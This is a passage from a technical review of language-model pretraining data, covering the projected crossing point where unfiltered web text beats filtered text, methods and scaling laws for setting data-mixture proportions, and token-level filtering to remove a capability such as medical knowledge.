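Selecting data against a trusted target can exclude misleading examples if their errors are severe enough. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) proves this for a small regression problem in which about half of the examples have corrupted answers. The method fits a model to every subset of a given size and keeps the subset whose model does best on clean target data. If there are enough clean examples, the probability that this subset contains any corrupted ones falls to zero as the corruption grows more severe. However, nobody can try every subset of a web crawl, and the theorem covers only gross errors, while a plausible falsehood may barely change the loss on the target.

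### The projection to 10^30 FLOP

All the measured crossings involve tiny samples. To estimate when the whole crawl of 240 trillion tokens would beat its RefinedWeb version, Mohri and colleagues fitted a curve for each model size, giving the training tokens needed for a crossing as a function of the size of the pool. Every point on such a curve is a possible crossing, so they needed another condition to pick one. They tried two:

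- **600 tokens per parameter**, a ratio taken from the model DeepSeek V4. The condition fixes the length of the run, and the curve gives the pool for which a run of that length just reaches the crossing.
- **Four epochs**, a common limit for repetition. The curve gives the pool for which the crossing comes after exactly four passes.

Each condition gives one pool size and one compute budget per model. A power law through these points, extended to 240 trillion tokens, puts the crossing near 10^30 FLOP under both conditions. The agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because C = 6ND shows that the two conditions describe very different runs:

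| Condition | Parameters | Training tokens | Passes over the crawl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four epochs | 170 trillion | 960 trillion | 4 |
| 20 tokens per parameter, for comparison | 91 trillion | 1,800 trillion | 8 |
| 600 tokens per parameter | 17 trillion | 10,000 trillion | 42 |

The largest current pre-training runs use about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 2,000 times too little for using no filter to work best. Mohri and colleagues cite a forecast of 10^29 FLOP by 2030, still ten times too little. If pre-training compute keeps growing fourfold a year, it will reach the required amount in about five and a half years.

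The projection extrapolates a long way. By interpolation in the table of crossings, the 1-billion-parameter model would need four epochs with a pool of about 3 billion tokens, at 7 × 10^19 FLOP. From there to the projected crossing, the pool grows 80,000-fold and the compute about 14-billion-fold, so compute rises with roughly the square of the pool size. An error of 0.2 in that exponent would change the projected compute by a factor of about ten.

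Both power laws fit their points with R² above 0.99, but each fit uses at most five model sizes. Some of the points are also extrapolations. Where a run on unfiltered text ended before the crossing, Mohri and colleagues extended its loss curve to estimate where the crossing would have been. They mark estimates above about 120 epochs as unreliable, because the loss can start rising before the two curves meet. The projection therefore supports only a rough conclusion, that the crossing is far beyond today's runs but may not remain so for long.

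### Assumptions that could move the crossing

The 10^30 FLOP threshold is where using no filter starts to beat one particular filter, the RefinedWeb rules. A looser filter would keep more text and should be harder to beat, so some light filtering could remain the best choice well past that point.

The projection is based on average loss over three sets of text. Some of the reported losses are on held-out text from the crawl, which favours the unfiltered pool, since a model trained only on English can't be expected to predict other languages. The benchmark results don't have this problem and agree with the losses, but easy multiple-choice questions are a weak test of harder abilities.

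The best loss researchers can get from a dataset depends on how well they know how to train on it. Mohri and colleagues used batches of 524,288 tokens for every run, but *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) finds that repeated data need smaller batches than usual. With 524,288-token batches, one pass over the 14 million DCLM-Baseline tokens takes 27 training steps, so the 500-step warm-up, during which the learning rate is still rising, lasts into the 19th pass. Better settings would probably help the filtered datasets more, because they are repeated more often, and so move the crossing to higher compute.

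A 10-billion-token sample holds one in every 24,000 tokens of the crawl, so even a page with a thousand copies will rarely appear twice. The samples therefore had almost no duplicates, unlike the full crawl. Mohri and colleagues doubt that this difference matters much. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) gives some reason to disagree, because it finds that repeated text inside a corpus wastes compute. In its experiments, repeated text made up 10% of the tokens, and the largest model had 344 million parameters. A developer who gives up quality filters should probably still remove duplicates.

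*Text written by people.* The crawl dates from before 2023. Later crawls contain more AI-generated pages, and their effect on the crossing is unknown.

Every model in the study was dense, meaning that it used all of its parameters for every token. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks. Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* that such models overfit sooner. With 80 million parameters active per token, repeating the data began to harm them at 4 passes, compared with about 8 for dense models, and the damage depended mainly on total parameters. They should therefore exhaust a filtered dataset at a lower compute budget, which would let unfiltered data overtake it sooner. But the projected runs also repeat the unfiltered crawl, up to 42 times, so the net effect is uncertain.

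### Evidence since May 2026

Jha and colleagues also came closest to an independent test. They trained 80-million-parameter models on 1.6 billion tokens from the raw crawl, DCLM-Baseline or a mixture of the two. One pass over raw text gave a lower loss than 32 passes over 50 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline. This comparison slightly favored the filter, which shrinks the crawl by a factor of more than 40 and so would have left fewer than 40 million of the 1.6 billion raw tokens.

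The results of the same experiments depended heavily on repetition. With an equal number of passes, a larger share of filtered text always gave a better model. Jha and colleagues expect some intermediate filter to beat both extremes, which agrees with the earlier evidence for loosening thresholds gradually. Their test fixed the length of training, so it doesn't show the lowest loss that either dataset could reach. They also found that dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, greatly reduced the harm from heavy repetition, while weight decay made almost no difference. Mohri and colleagues tuned only weight decay, so their filtered datasets may have produced better models with dropout.

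Fang and colleagues found that ten passes over DCLM-Baseline can beat one pass over a pool ten times as large. This may still be consistent with the findings above, because they compared the two at equal compute, and the larger pool may overtake DCLM-Baseline only after several passes. The larger pool had also already been filtered with the RefinedWeb rules, so the experiment compares a strict filter with a looser one.

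Filtering still helps when no data repeat. *TBDFiltering* (2026) trained Gemma 3 models of several sizes on 172 billion tokens from three common web datasets, and filtered text beat a random sample on eight benchmarks. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) found that discarding failed attempts had mixed effects when fine-tuning AI agents, and cites Mohri and colleagues in support. This finding is similar to theirs but comes from a different kind of training, so it adds little evidence about web text.

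Developers have been relying less on crude rules, but they still filter. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) calculates that the usual hand-written rules would remove 80% to 88% of the tokens in its web text on science, code and mathematics, or about 1.8 trillion tokens. Those tokens make up 13% of the unique tokens in the mixture. The developers sort pages by subject and filter each subject separately, still using trained quality classifiers. *CuraWeb* (2026) combines rules with signals from a model to distinguish good pages that are full of symbols from poor pages. Rules that penalise unusual symbols will reject a page of equations along with a page of garbage, so these changes may be stronger evidence that the rules are bad than that junk is useful for training.

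### A run limited by compute today

A compute-optimal run at 5 × 10^26 FLOP would use 41 trillion tokens. RefinedWeb's filtering rules would leave about 24 trillion tokens of the crawl if they keep 10%, the share reported for the full crawl, or 31 trillion if they keep 13%, as in the small sample. The run would therefore go through the filtered text less than twice, and that much repetition does almost no harm. Without the rules, about nine in ten of the run's tokens would come from text that the rules reject. For a general model trained on the whole web, the no-filter result is no reason to stop filtering at this scale.

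A developer with plenty of compute and a small pool, however, may do better without the RefinedWeb rules. If the crossing rises with the square of the pool size, this would be true of a 5 × 10^26 FLOP run with a raw pool smaller than about 5 trillion tokens, and of a 10^24 FLOP run with one smaller than about 240 billion. These are rough figures from one fitted trend, and they apply to random samples of the crawl. A single-language pool already excludes the foreign text that makes up much of what the rules remove, so its crossing could be at a different level of compute.

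A developer in that position can test the choice with small runs that use the same tokens per parameter and number of epochs as the planned run. The comparison should include a lightly filtered version, and batch size and dropout should be tuned separately for the runs on filtered text. Otherwise the unfiltered text may look better only because the settings were wrong for the filtered text.

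## Setting the proportions of different sources

Once the filtering is done, a developer still has to decide how many training tokens to take from each source. In a run of fixed length, more code means less of something else. Let h be the list of shares, one for each source, adding up to 1. The developer wants the mixture that minimises

w₁L₁(h) + w₂L₂(h) + … + w_K L_K(h)

where L_i is the held-out loss on target i after training on mixture h, and w_i is the importance of that target to the developer. The targets can be the sources themselves or separate benchmarks. The best h can differ a lot from w, because some subjects take more practice than others and text from one source can improve predictions on another.

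Even in steps of 10 percentage points, there are 8,008 ways to mix seven sources. That is too many to try, so all the methods below rely on small runs.

### Reweighting sources by excess loss

Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, adjusted the shares while a small model trained. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a small reference model on a starting mixture.
2. Train a second small model. At each step, compute its excess loss over the reference model on every source, as Rho-1 does for every token. Multiply each source's share by e^(η × excess loss), where η is a constant, and rescale the shares to add up to 1.
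3. Average the shares over the whole run and train the large model on that average.

If two sources start with equal shares, η = 1 and their excess losses are 0.3 and 0.1, their next shares are 55% and 45%. The aim is to lower the largest excess loss on any source, so the developer does not choose a target.

On the Pile, this made training 2.6 times as fast as with its default shares, and the shares carried over to models 30 times as large as the small ones. But *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (Yuan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the shares vary widely from step to step, so the small model needs a long run before the average settles.

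### Predicting the loss of a mixture

Most later methods train many small models on different fixed mixtures, fit a formula that predicts loss from the shares, and choose the mixture with the lowest prediction. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixing Laws*, used the formula

L_i(h) = c_i + k_i exp(t_i1 h₁ + t_i2 h₂ + … + t_iK h_K)

Here c_i is the part of the loss that changing the mixture can't remove, k_i scales the rest, and t_ij measures the effect of source j on target i. A negative t_ij means the source helps. They fitted this law to small runs and used ordinary power laws to extend it to larger models and longer training.

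In *RegMix*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) replaced the formula with a large set of decision trees fitted to 512 tiny training runs. They searched for the mixture with the best predicted result and used it unchanged for the large model. This works only if the ranking of mixtures by performance is the same at every scale.

In *AutoScale* (2024), Kang, Sun and colleagues trained models of the final size on less data, fitted power laws to those runs, and extrapolated the best mixture itself to the full run.

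### A worked example with two sources

Suppose a developer mixes web text and code and cares equally about the loss on each. Let h be the share of code, so web text has 1 − h. Some invented constants for the exponential law are

L_web = 2.4 + exp(−2(1 − h) − 0.5h) = 2.4 + exp(−2 + 1.5h)

L_code = 1.0 + 2 exp(−(1 − h) − 6h) = 1.0 + 2 exp(−1 − 5h)

Each source helps with the other, but less than it helps with its own kind of text. At the best mixture, a little more code raises the web loss by exactly as much as it lowers the code loss:

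1.5 exp(−2 + 1.5h) = 10 exp(−1 − 5h)

Taking logarithms gives 6.5h = ln(10/1.5) + 1, so h = 0.446.

| Share of code | Web loss | Code loss | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.535 | 1.736 | 2.136 |
| 10% | 2.557 | 1.446 | 2.002 |
| 25% | 2.597 | 1.211 | 1.904 |
| 35% | 2.629 | 1.128 | 1.878 |
| 44.6% | 2.664 | 1.079 | 1.872 |
| 55% | 2.709 | 1.047 | 1.878 |

The first 10% of code helps far more than any later 10%. The curve is almost flat near the optimum, and any share of code from 35% to 55% comes within 0.007 of the lowest average. The choice of target matters more than the exact share within that range. If the target gives web text a weight of 80% and code 20%, the best share of code falls to 23%.

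### Choosing the small runs

These methods differ in almost every practical detail, and their designers rarely tested the alternatives. Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, did so while preparing the data for Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. They list the designs as follows:

| Method | Size of the small models | Number of runs | What the researchers fitted |
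|---|---|---|---|
| Data mixing laws | 70 to 410 million parameters | 20 for 7 sources | Exponential law |
| RegMix | 1 million | 512 for 17 sources | Decision trees |
| AutoScale | Same as the final model | 2 per source, plus 1 | Power law |
| Olmix | 30 million | 3 per source, plus 3 | Exponential law, separately for each task |

One study divided DCLM web text into 24 topics and trained pairs of models on the same mixtures, one small and one with 1 billion parameters. The rank correlation between the small and large models' results was above 0.89 when the small models had at least 15 million parameters, but only 0.73 when they had 1 million, the size that RegMix uses. RegMix trains a very large number of these small models, but that can't fully make up for how poorly they predict the ranking of mixtures at the larger size.

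The number of runs needed grew in proportion to the number of sources. The type of regression that predicted best depended on the number of runs, which may explain why several earlier teams each reported that their own type worked well. The exponential law gave the best downstream results overall.

For 24 topics, the rule in the table gives 75 runs. At 100 tokens per parameter, these runs would take about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, or 7% of the compute needed to train a 1-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens. They would take a negligible share of the compute for a much larger final run.

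Chen, Murray and colleagues also limit repetition, which none of the six earlier methods they compare do. If a source has U_i tokens, the run has D tokens and the developer allows r passes, then

h_i ≤ rU_i / D

A source with 5 billion tokens and a limit of four passes can supply at most 20 billion tokens, which is 20% of a 100-billion-token run but only 2% of a trillion-token run. The best feasible mixture can therefore change with the length of the run, even when the proportions that would be best without the limit stay the same.

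Developers also keep changing their datasets. When sources change, Chen, Murray and colleagues keep the relative shares of the unchanged sources fixed and search only for their combined share and the shares of the changed sources. Over five updates that ended with 64 sources, this gave 95% of the improvement from a full new search after each update, with 74% fewer small runs. It works less well if the changed sources affect the same tasks as the unchanged ones. Including some of the unchanged sources in the search gave 98% of the improvement, with 67% fewer runs than the full searches.

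### Why the loss on one source depends on all the others

In *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, Dai and Zheng (2026) assume that a model has room only for the most valuable patterns, which they call skills. A similar idea underlies Mohri and colleagues' matrix model. Sources share the common skills, such as grammar, but differ in the rare ones. The value of a skill is its frequency in the mixture times the loss from not having it. Adding code makes rare programming skills more valuable, so they displace rare skills from other sources. The loss on legal text can then rise even if the share of legal text in the mixture stays the same.

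Competition for capacity cannot explain the best mixture, however. Training on shares h minimises the losses weighted by h, and the developer wants to minimise the losses weighted by w, so the solution would always be h = w. Dai and Zheng therefore add a term for learning each skill from a limited number of examples:

L_i(h) ≈ c_i x_i^(−b_i) + A_i (D h_i)^(−a_i) + E_i

where x_i is the number of skills learned from source i, which depends on every share and on the model's size. The second term depends only on the number of tokens from that source and is larger for subjects that are hard to learn. The best mixture shifts towards those.

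For example, two equally important sources might have a₁ = a₂ = 0.5, with A four times as large for the second. The capacity term alone would give equal shares. The second term alone would give shares in the ratio 4^(1/1.5) ≈ 2.5, or 72% for the second source. The best share for that source therefore lies between 50% and 72%. Extra compute moves it towards 50% if used to train the same model for longer, which shrinks the second term, and towards 72% if used to train a larger model on the same number of tokens, which shrinks the capacity term.

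Dai and Zheng tested the formula on 64 models of 1 billion parameters, each trained on a different mixture of 17 sources from the Pile. The formula predicted the losses of held-out models with an average relative error of 1.5%, using 85 fitted constants. The next best law from earlier work had an error of 2.2% and needed 595 constants, a large number to fit to at most 1,088 measured losses.

The exponential law had a relative error of 7.0%, which seems to contradict its good results in Olmix. Its absolute error was 0.059, close to the 0.052 of the law with 595 constants, so the relative error probably comes from a few sources with very low losses. A formula can also predict losses that are too high or too low and still lead to the right mixture, if its errors are similar for all mixtures.

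The theory treats the model as a linear regression and assumes that sources never share rare skills. On artificial data, its predictions stayed accurate when sources shared up to 40% of the rare skills. The formula covers only loss on the training sources, so a developer who cares about benchmark scores needs another step.

### Whether the best mixture changes with scale

The 595-constant law comes from Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, who proposed two extensions of the Chinchilla formula. In the additive law, the mixture only changes the floor:

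L = E + 1/(C₁h₁^γ₁ + … + C_K h_K^γ_K) + A/N^α + B/D^β

The shares appear in one term, which contains neither N nor D, so the same mixture is best at every scale. In the joint law, A and B also depend on the shares:

A(h) = (C₁ᴬh₁ + … + C_Kᴬh_K)^γᴬ, and likewise for B(h)

A mixture that works well for small models can then work badly for large ones. A(h) and B(h) matter less as N and D grow, so the best mixture approaches the one that minimises the floor. Suppose the floor is lowest at 30% code, the other terms together are lowest at 50%, and both matter equally at a small scale, so the best share there is about 40%. Reducing the other terms tenfold would move the best share to about 32%, but if α and β are both 0.35, that takes about 700 times as many parameters and 700 times as many tokens. A change this slow would be easy to miss between neighbouring scales, but it could matter between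 the smallest proxy run and a frontier model.

Shukor and colleagues fitted both laws to language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and predicted the losses of models with 3 and 7 billion. These are the average errors for five of the seven sources:

| Source | Additive law | Joint law |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 2.09% | 1.62% |
| Books | 0.80% | 1.19% |
| C4 | 0.31% | 0.34% |
| GitHub | 1.17% | 2.51% |
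| Common Crawl | 0.58% | 0.90% |

The joint law contains the additive one as a special case, so it always fits the small runs at least as well, but in this test it extrapolated better only for arXiv. The test is weak evidence on whether the best mixture changes with scale, because the larger models used only four mixtures at 3 billion parameters and one at 7 billion. For an 8-billion-parameter model trained on text and images, the two laws led to mixtures that performed about equally well. The small language-model runs together took 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP, four times as much as the 7-billion-parameter run, though Shukor and colleagues report that far fewer mixtures are enough for a satisfactory fit.

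Both laws also inherit a weakness from Chinchilla. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) found in *Skaling* that adding separate terms for N and D mispredicts the loss by several percent when one is very large relative to the other. If the small runs use 20 tokens per parameter and the final run uses 1,000, such an error could be larger than the differences between mixtures.

Other experiments give better evidence that the best mixture changes with scale. Dai and Zheng fitted their formula to models with 200 million parameters trained on 8 billion tokens, then calculated the best mixture for 700 million parameters and 16 billion tokens. A model trained on that mixture had a lower loss than one trained on the best mixture for the smaller scale. In a second test with 1 billion parameters, the recalculated mixture again beat the small-scale one, and it matched a mixture from the additive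 law that Shukor and colleagues had fitted to much larger runs.

Yuan and colleagues found that some sources swapped places in order of importance when the data grew tenfold. Power laws fitted to the smaller runs also failed to predict the losses on Stack Exchange and Hacker News at the larger scale. This is a problem for AutoScale, which assumes that the best proportions change exponentially with scale. Roughly, if the best ratio of code to web text doubles from one scale to the next, AutoScale assumes it will double again. A wrong extrapolation can give worse results than ignoring scale. In Yuan and colleagues' comparison of 1-billion-parameter models, AutoScale's mixture averaged 46.2% on 13 benchmarks, while RegMix, which ignores scale, reached 48.2%.

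Li, Gu and Zhang (2026), in *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, derive a law called CAMEL from the same idea of competition for capacity:

L = C + K₁/(η₁^α₁ M^β₁) + … + K_k/(η_k^α_k M^β_k)

M is the model's size, and η_i is the share of the training text that belongs to hidden subject i. A hidden subject can draw on several sources; reasoning, for example, draws on code and mathematics. Each subject has its own exponent for model size, so the best mixture changes as the model grows.

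Li, Gu and Zhang first checked that capacity does not grow evenly across subjects, by training small, medium and large models on one mixture of mathematics and general knowledge. For mathematics, moving from the small to the large model lowered the loss 2.4 times as much as moving from small to medium. For knowledge, the ratio was 4.3, so the largest model gained disproportionately on knowledge. Their fitted law gives knowledge a larger share of the mixture as models grow, and mathematics and code a smaller one. This trend is a prediction, and they trained a full-scale model at only one target size.

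### Knowledge that a small model cannot learn

All these laws are smooth, but what a model learns from a source can change suddenly. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found that a model learns almost nothing from a rare, fact-heavy source until the model's size or the source's share passes a threshold, and then abruptly learns much of the source's content.

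Competition for capacity can explain the jump. Suppose that a rare source holds many facts, all equally common. They are equally useful to the model, so they all become worth learning at about the same share of the training data. Below that share, the model's capacity is better used on more frequent patterns in web text. If the frequency of web patterns falls as their rank to the power −1.5, a model with room for ten times as many patterns reaches patterns about 32 times rarer, and the share that the rare source needs falls by the same factor.

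If the small proxy models are all below the threshold, extra text from the rare source uses up tokens without visible benefit, so the fitted law will give an optimal share near zero, even though the large model might have learned the facts easily. More proxy runs of the same size would not reveal the mistake.

### Sources that help or hinder one another

In *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy*, Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026) began by estimating how sources affect particular abilities without training new models. They collected benchmark results for 52 open models with 70 million to 20 billion parameters and sorted the models' training data into eight domains, such as code, books and mathematics. In their scaling law, each domain raises or lowers the exponent β, which sets how fast the loss on a benchmark falls as the amount of data grows.

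Code and mathematics had the strongest positive effects on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, while books and encyclopaedias had negative effects. Removing code from one open dataset lowered the fitted exponent on HumanEval from 0.45 to 0.18. With an exponent of 0.45, using ten times as much data shrinks the law's data term by 65%, compared with only 34% at 0.18. Including these domain effects in the law raised the share of variation it explained on HumanEval from 41% to 92%.

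A second version of the law includes terms for pairs of domains. Code appeared to reinforce both science and mathematics, while mathematics and books appeared to interfere with each other. These pair effects are much less certain. Including them raised the median share of variation explained only from 90.6% to 91.2%, and the test mixtures did not use them. Public models also differ in many ways besides their data, so two domains might seem to reinforce each other because the same skilled developers include both.

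The researchers then trained models on the mixtures that the law predicted to be best and worst for each task. The table gives bits per byte, where lower is better:

| Task | Model size | Equal shares | Predicted best | Predicted worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 30 million | 1.268 | 1.110 | 1.503 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 30 million | 1.818 | 1.779 | 1.935 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 30 million | 1.451 | 1.513 | 1.551 |
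| HumanEval | 150 million | 0.868 | 0.721 | 1.058 |
| GSM8K | 150 million | 1.643 | 1.402 | 1.591 |
| IFEval | 150 million | 1.366 | 1.324 | 1.365 |

The predicted best mixture beat the predicted worst every time. On HumanEval, the gap between them at 30 million parameters was 31% of the score that equal shares achieved, but much of that gap came from the worst mixture's poor score. The predicted best mixture improved on equal shares by 12% at 30 million parameters and by 17% at 150 million.

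The predictions were less useful on other benchmarks. The mixture predicted to be best for IFEval did worse than equal shares at the smaller size, and the one predicted to be worst for GSM8K did better than equal shares at the larger size. A developer would also have guessed, without the predictions, that code and mathematics help with programming. The predictions would be more valuable if they led to better mixtures than an experienced person would choose for the same task.

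### Tuned mixtures against simple ones

Yuan and colleagues propose a Bayesian method intended to stabilize the source proportions, which fluctuate in DoReMi. A small network takes the current loss on each source and outputs a probability distribution over mixtures. The method samples a mixture from this distribution, trains a tiny model on one batch, and updates the network to lower held-out loss. The final mixture is the mean of the distribution.

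They compared it with older methods by training 1-billion-parameter models on 150 billion tokens from 17 sources in the Pile. The baseline labelled "Pile-CC" is apparently that collection's web text alone:

| Mixture | Average accuracy | Compute for the search (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Shares set by hand | 45.8% | none |
| AutoScale | 46.2% | 2.6 × 10^17 |
| Pile-CC | 47.8% | none |
| DoReMi | 47.9% | 2.1 × 10^18 |
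| RegMix | 48.2% | 3.1 × 10^18 |
| Bayesian reweighting | 48.5% | 2.4 × 10^16 |

Most of the improvement over the hand-set shares requires no search. If one web source already beats them by 2 points, they are a weak baseline, and DoReMi's 2.6-fold speed-up over the default Pile mixture looks less impressive. The Bayesian method beats RegMix by 0.3 points, about as much as identical runs varied in the experiments on benchmark-targeted ranking. Its search uses less than 1% of the compute of RegMix's search, but RegMix's search itself takes only 0.3% as much compute as training the final model (9 × 10^20 FLOP).

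Oddly, the method's lead seems to come from not optimising its target too hard. The target was held-out loss on text from Pile-CC, so a search that succeeded completely would presumably choose mostly Pile-CC. The method did so when Yuan and colleagues removed its probability distribution, which a penalty pulls towards an even spread. With the distribution, the method gave Pile-CC only 59% and Wikipedia 31%. The Wikipedia share amounts to 46.5 billion tokens, or about 11 passes over a collection as large as the one used for Chinchilla.

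A second test used only two sources, GitHub code and emails from the energy company Enron. RegMix averaged 33.2%, compared with 37.7% for proportions set by hand, 38.2% for DoReMi and 38.4% for the Bayesian method. With two sources there is only one proportion to set, so a developer could simply have tried ten mixtures.

Tuning helped more in the tests of CAMEL on mid-training, a later stage in which developers use a smaller amount of better text. Li, Gu and Zhang fitted the law to mixture-of-experts models with up to 7 billion parameters and trained one with 55 billion, of which 1.2 billion are active for each token. The weighted average over seven benchmarks was 53.2% with CAMEL, 52.6% with the method of Shukor and colleagues, 51.9% with the exponential law, 51.4% with shares optimised on a small model, and 49.6% with the best of many hand-designed recipes tried at full size.

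The lead over the hand-designed recipe is probably real, but the ranking of the fitted laws is uncertain. HumanEval scores ranged from 35% to 45%, and each has a standard error of about 4 points because the benchmark has only 164 problems.

Olmix reports the largest gain. On 52 tasks, its mixtures performed about 12% better than the natural distribution, in which each source's share is proportional to its size, and they reached the same performance in a third of the training steps. Those tasks include mathematics and code, which are poorly represented in a pool consisting mostly of web pages. The 13 benchmarks in the Pile comparison test common sense, reading and science, for which ordinary web text is well suited. So tuning is most worthwhile when the developer wants abilities that a model would learn only slowly from the natural distribution.

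### A procedure for setting the proportions

1. Choose the target tasks and their weights before running anything, since a change of target can move the best mixture more than a change of method.
2. Calculate the largest share that each source can have without too many passes. A very scarce source can repeat more often than the main text.
3. Set up several simple mixtures to beat, including natural proportions, equal shares, the best single source, and a mixture chosen by someone with experience.
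4. Train at least three small models per source, each with 15 million parameters or more, on varied mixtures. Fit the exponential law separately for each task, and keep some of the runs out of the fit to test it.
5. Find the mixture with the lowest predicted loss within the limits on repetition. Because the curve is usually flat near the optimum, choose the more even of two mixtures with similar predictions.
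6. Repeat a few runs with much larger models. Li, Gu and Zhang got the most accurate predictions for their budget by concentrating runs at the smallest and largest sizes instead of spreading them evenly.
7. Train the tuned mixture and the best simple one at the largest affordable scale, with more than one seed if possible.

Several results should make a developer distrust the recommended mixture:

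- It puts nearly everything on one source. The held-out text may come from that source, or the fitted formula may be extrapolating beyond the mixtures in the small runs.
- A rare source gets almost nothing, although it holds facts that the final model should know. A run with a larger model and a deliberately higher share can show whether the small models were below the threshold.
- Two types of regression fit the held-out runs equally well but recommend mixtures that perform differently in a larger run. There are then probably too few small runs for the number of sources.
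- The best shares move between the small and large proxy runs, but not in a steady direction. In that case, use the result from the largest runs and do not extrapolate.
- The tuned mixture beats natural proportions but not the hand-made mixture. The search has then found only what the developer already knew, and the hand-made mixture is the safer choice.

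## Removing a capability by filtering its training data

Developers also filter data to make a model worse at one subject, such as weapons, while harming its other abilities as little as possible. They can instead train a finished model to refuse certain questions, or try to erase the knowledge with further training, which researchers call unlearning. Both methods tend to leave the knowledge recoverable, often with a little extra training. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, propose keeping the capability out from the start.

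### The compute slowdown

A filter that works raises the loss on the removed domain, but a rise of 0.3, say, is hard to interpret by itself. Rathi and Radford therefore convert the loss into compute. Suppose a filtered model uses compute C_f and reaches some loss on held-out text from the removed domain. Let C_b be the compute that an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss. The compute slowdown is

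slowdown = C_f/C_b

A slowdown of 1 means the filter had no effect, and a slowdown of 100 means the filtered model used 100 times as much compute as an unfiltered model would need to perform equally well in the removed domain. The slowdown is the inverse of the compute multiplier, measured only on that domain.

Rathi and Radford's largest models have 1.8 billion parameters. At the compute-optimal 20 tokens per parameter, one run takes about 4 × 10^20 FLOP. They removed medical text, either by dropping single tokens or by dropping whole documents:

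| Filter | Slowdown on medical text | Compute an unfiltered model would need (FLOP) | Size of that unfiltered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single tokens | 7,000 | 5.7 × 10^16 | 22 million parameters |
| Whole documents | about 30 | 1.3 × 10^19 | 330 million parameters |

So the token-filtered model predicts medical articles about as well as an unfiltered model one-eightieth of its size. The exact figure is uncertain, because an unfiltered model that small would fall below the measured range, which starts at 61 million parameters. It would fall just inside the range if the parameter count left out the vocabulary table, which holds most of the smallest model's parameters. It is therefore safer to read the 7,000 as "thousands".

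The slowdown also makes the effect seem larger than the change in loss does. With the exponent of 0.05 that Kaplan and colleagues found, a 7,000-fold slowdown corresponds to a 56% higher loss, and a 30-fold slowdown corresponds to a 19% higher loss.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) gives the same comparison as a percentage. Two filters for biology text had compute penalties of 95% and 96%, meaning an unfiltered model would need only 5% or 4% of the compute to match the filtered one. These penalties are equivalent to slowdowns of 20x and 25x.

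### Labelling single tokens

Models small enough for most experiments show too little dangerous capability to measure, so Rathi and Radford used medical knowledge as a stand-in. They tried to remove it while keeping knowledge of biology, a closely related field. Their training data came from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages.

Medical text is scattered across documents. An article about hydroponic farming may contain one sentence on food poisoning, and a document filter has to keep or drop the whole article. Only 23% of the documents had no medical tokens. A document classifier flagged 18% of the documents, but only about half of the tokens in them were medical, so the filter would discard about as much non-medical text as medical text and still miss the medical sentences in other documents.

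Labelling tokens by hand would take far too long. Rathi and Radford did it in four steps:

1. They took a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable subject. Other language models described and sorted the features, which left 600 medical ones.
2. They labelled a token as medical if at least two of these features responded to it very strongly, at four standard deviations above their average.
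3. They extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one medical feature, and repeated this until nothing changed. In the phrase "insert the catheter", all the words then get the label, not just the last.
4. They trained a classifier with 224 million parameters on 8.2 million labelled tokens and ran it over the pool, because running the autoencoder over everything would have taken too much compute.

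The classifier combines a left-to-right model with a right-to-left one, because a word like "virus" can belong to medicine or computer security depending on the words on either side. Its F1 score on web pages was 0.894. A perfect classifier has an F1 of 1, and both missed tokens and false alarms lower the score.

Developers can use the labels for loss masking or for removal. Loss masking leaves medical tokens in the text but doesn't train the model to predict them, much as Rho-1 skips tokens to save compute. Removal, which gave the 7,000-fold slowdown, also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never reads it.

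### The effect on medicine and on nearby subjects

Rathi and Radford compared the two kinds of filter by training models of 521 million parameters and varying the share of tokens discarded from 3% to 50%. At the same loss on medical text, token filtering consistently gave a lower loss on biology.

After training to answer multiple-choice questions, the largest filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly lowered their biology scores and had no visible effect on other subjects. The difference between the filters was clearer in free-form answers. When the models were asked how adults usually get botulism, the document-filtered model's answer described contaminated food, with some errors. An answer from one of the token-filtered models gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes.

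Randomly flipping even a small share of labels made the filter much less effective, and further errors did less additional harm. A developer with a poor classifier can lower the threshold and discard more data, but this somewhat weakens the model's other capabilities. Starting the filter 40% of the way through training also made it about ten times less effective.

The type of filter also affected how well models learned to refuse questions about the removed subject. After the same refusal training, models with medical tokens removed refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford suggest that refusal is easier for the token-filtered model to learn because it only has to separate familiar tokens from unfamiliar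 ones. They also found that small token-filtered models were worse than the unfiltered model at telling neurology from infectious disease. Filtering would therefore probably make it harder for a developer to train a model to refuse some medical questions and answer others.

### Why the gap grows with compute

Both filters had larger slowdowns in larger models. To see what that implies, ignore the floor and write the loss on medical text as k_b C^(−γ_b) for unfiltered models and k_f C^(−γ_f) for filtered ones. Setting the two losses equal gives

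slowdown = (k_f/k_b)^(1/γ_b) × C^(1 − γ_f/γ_b)

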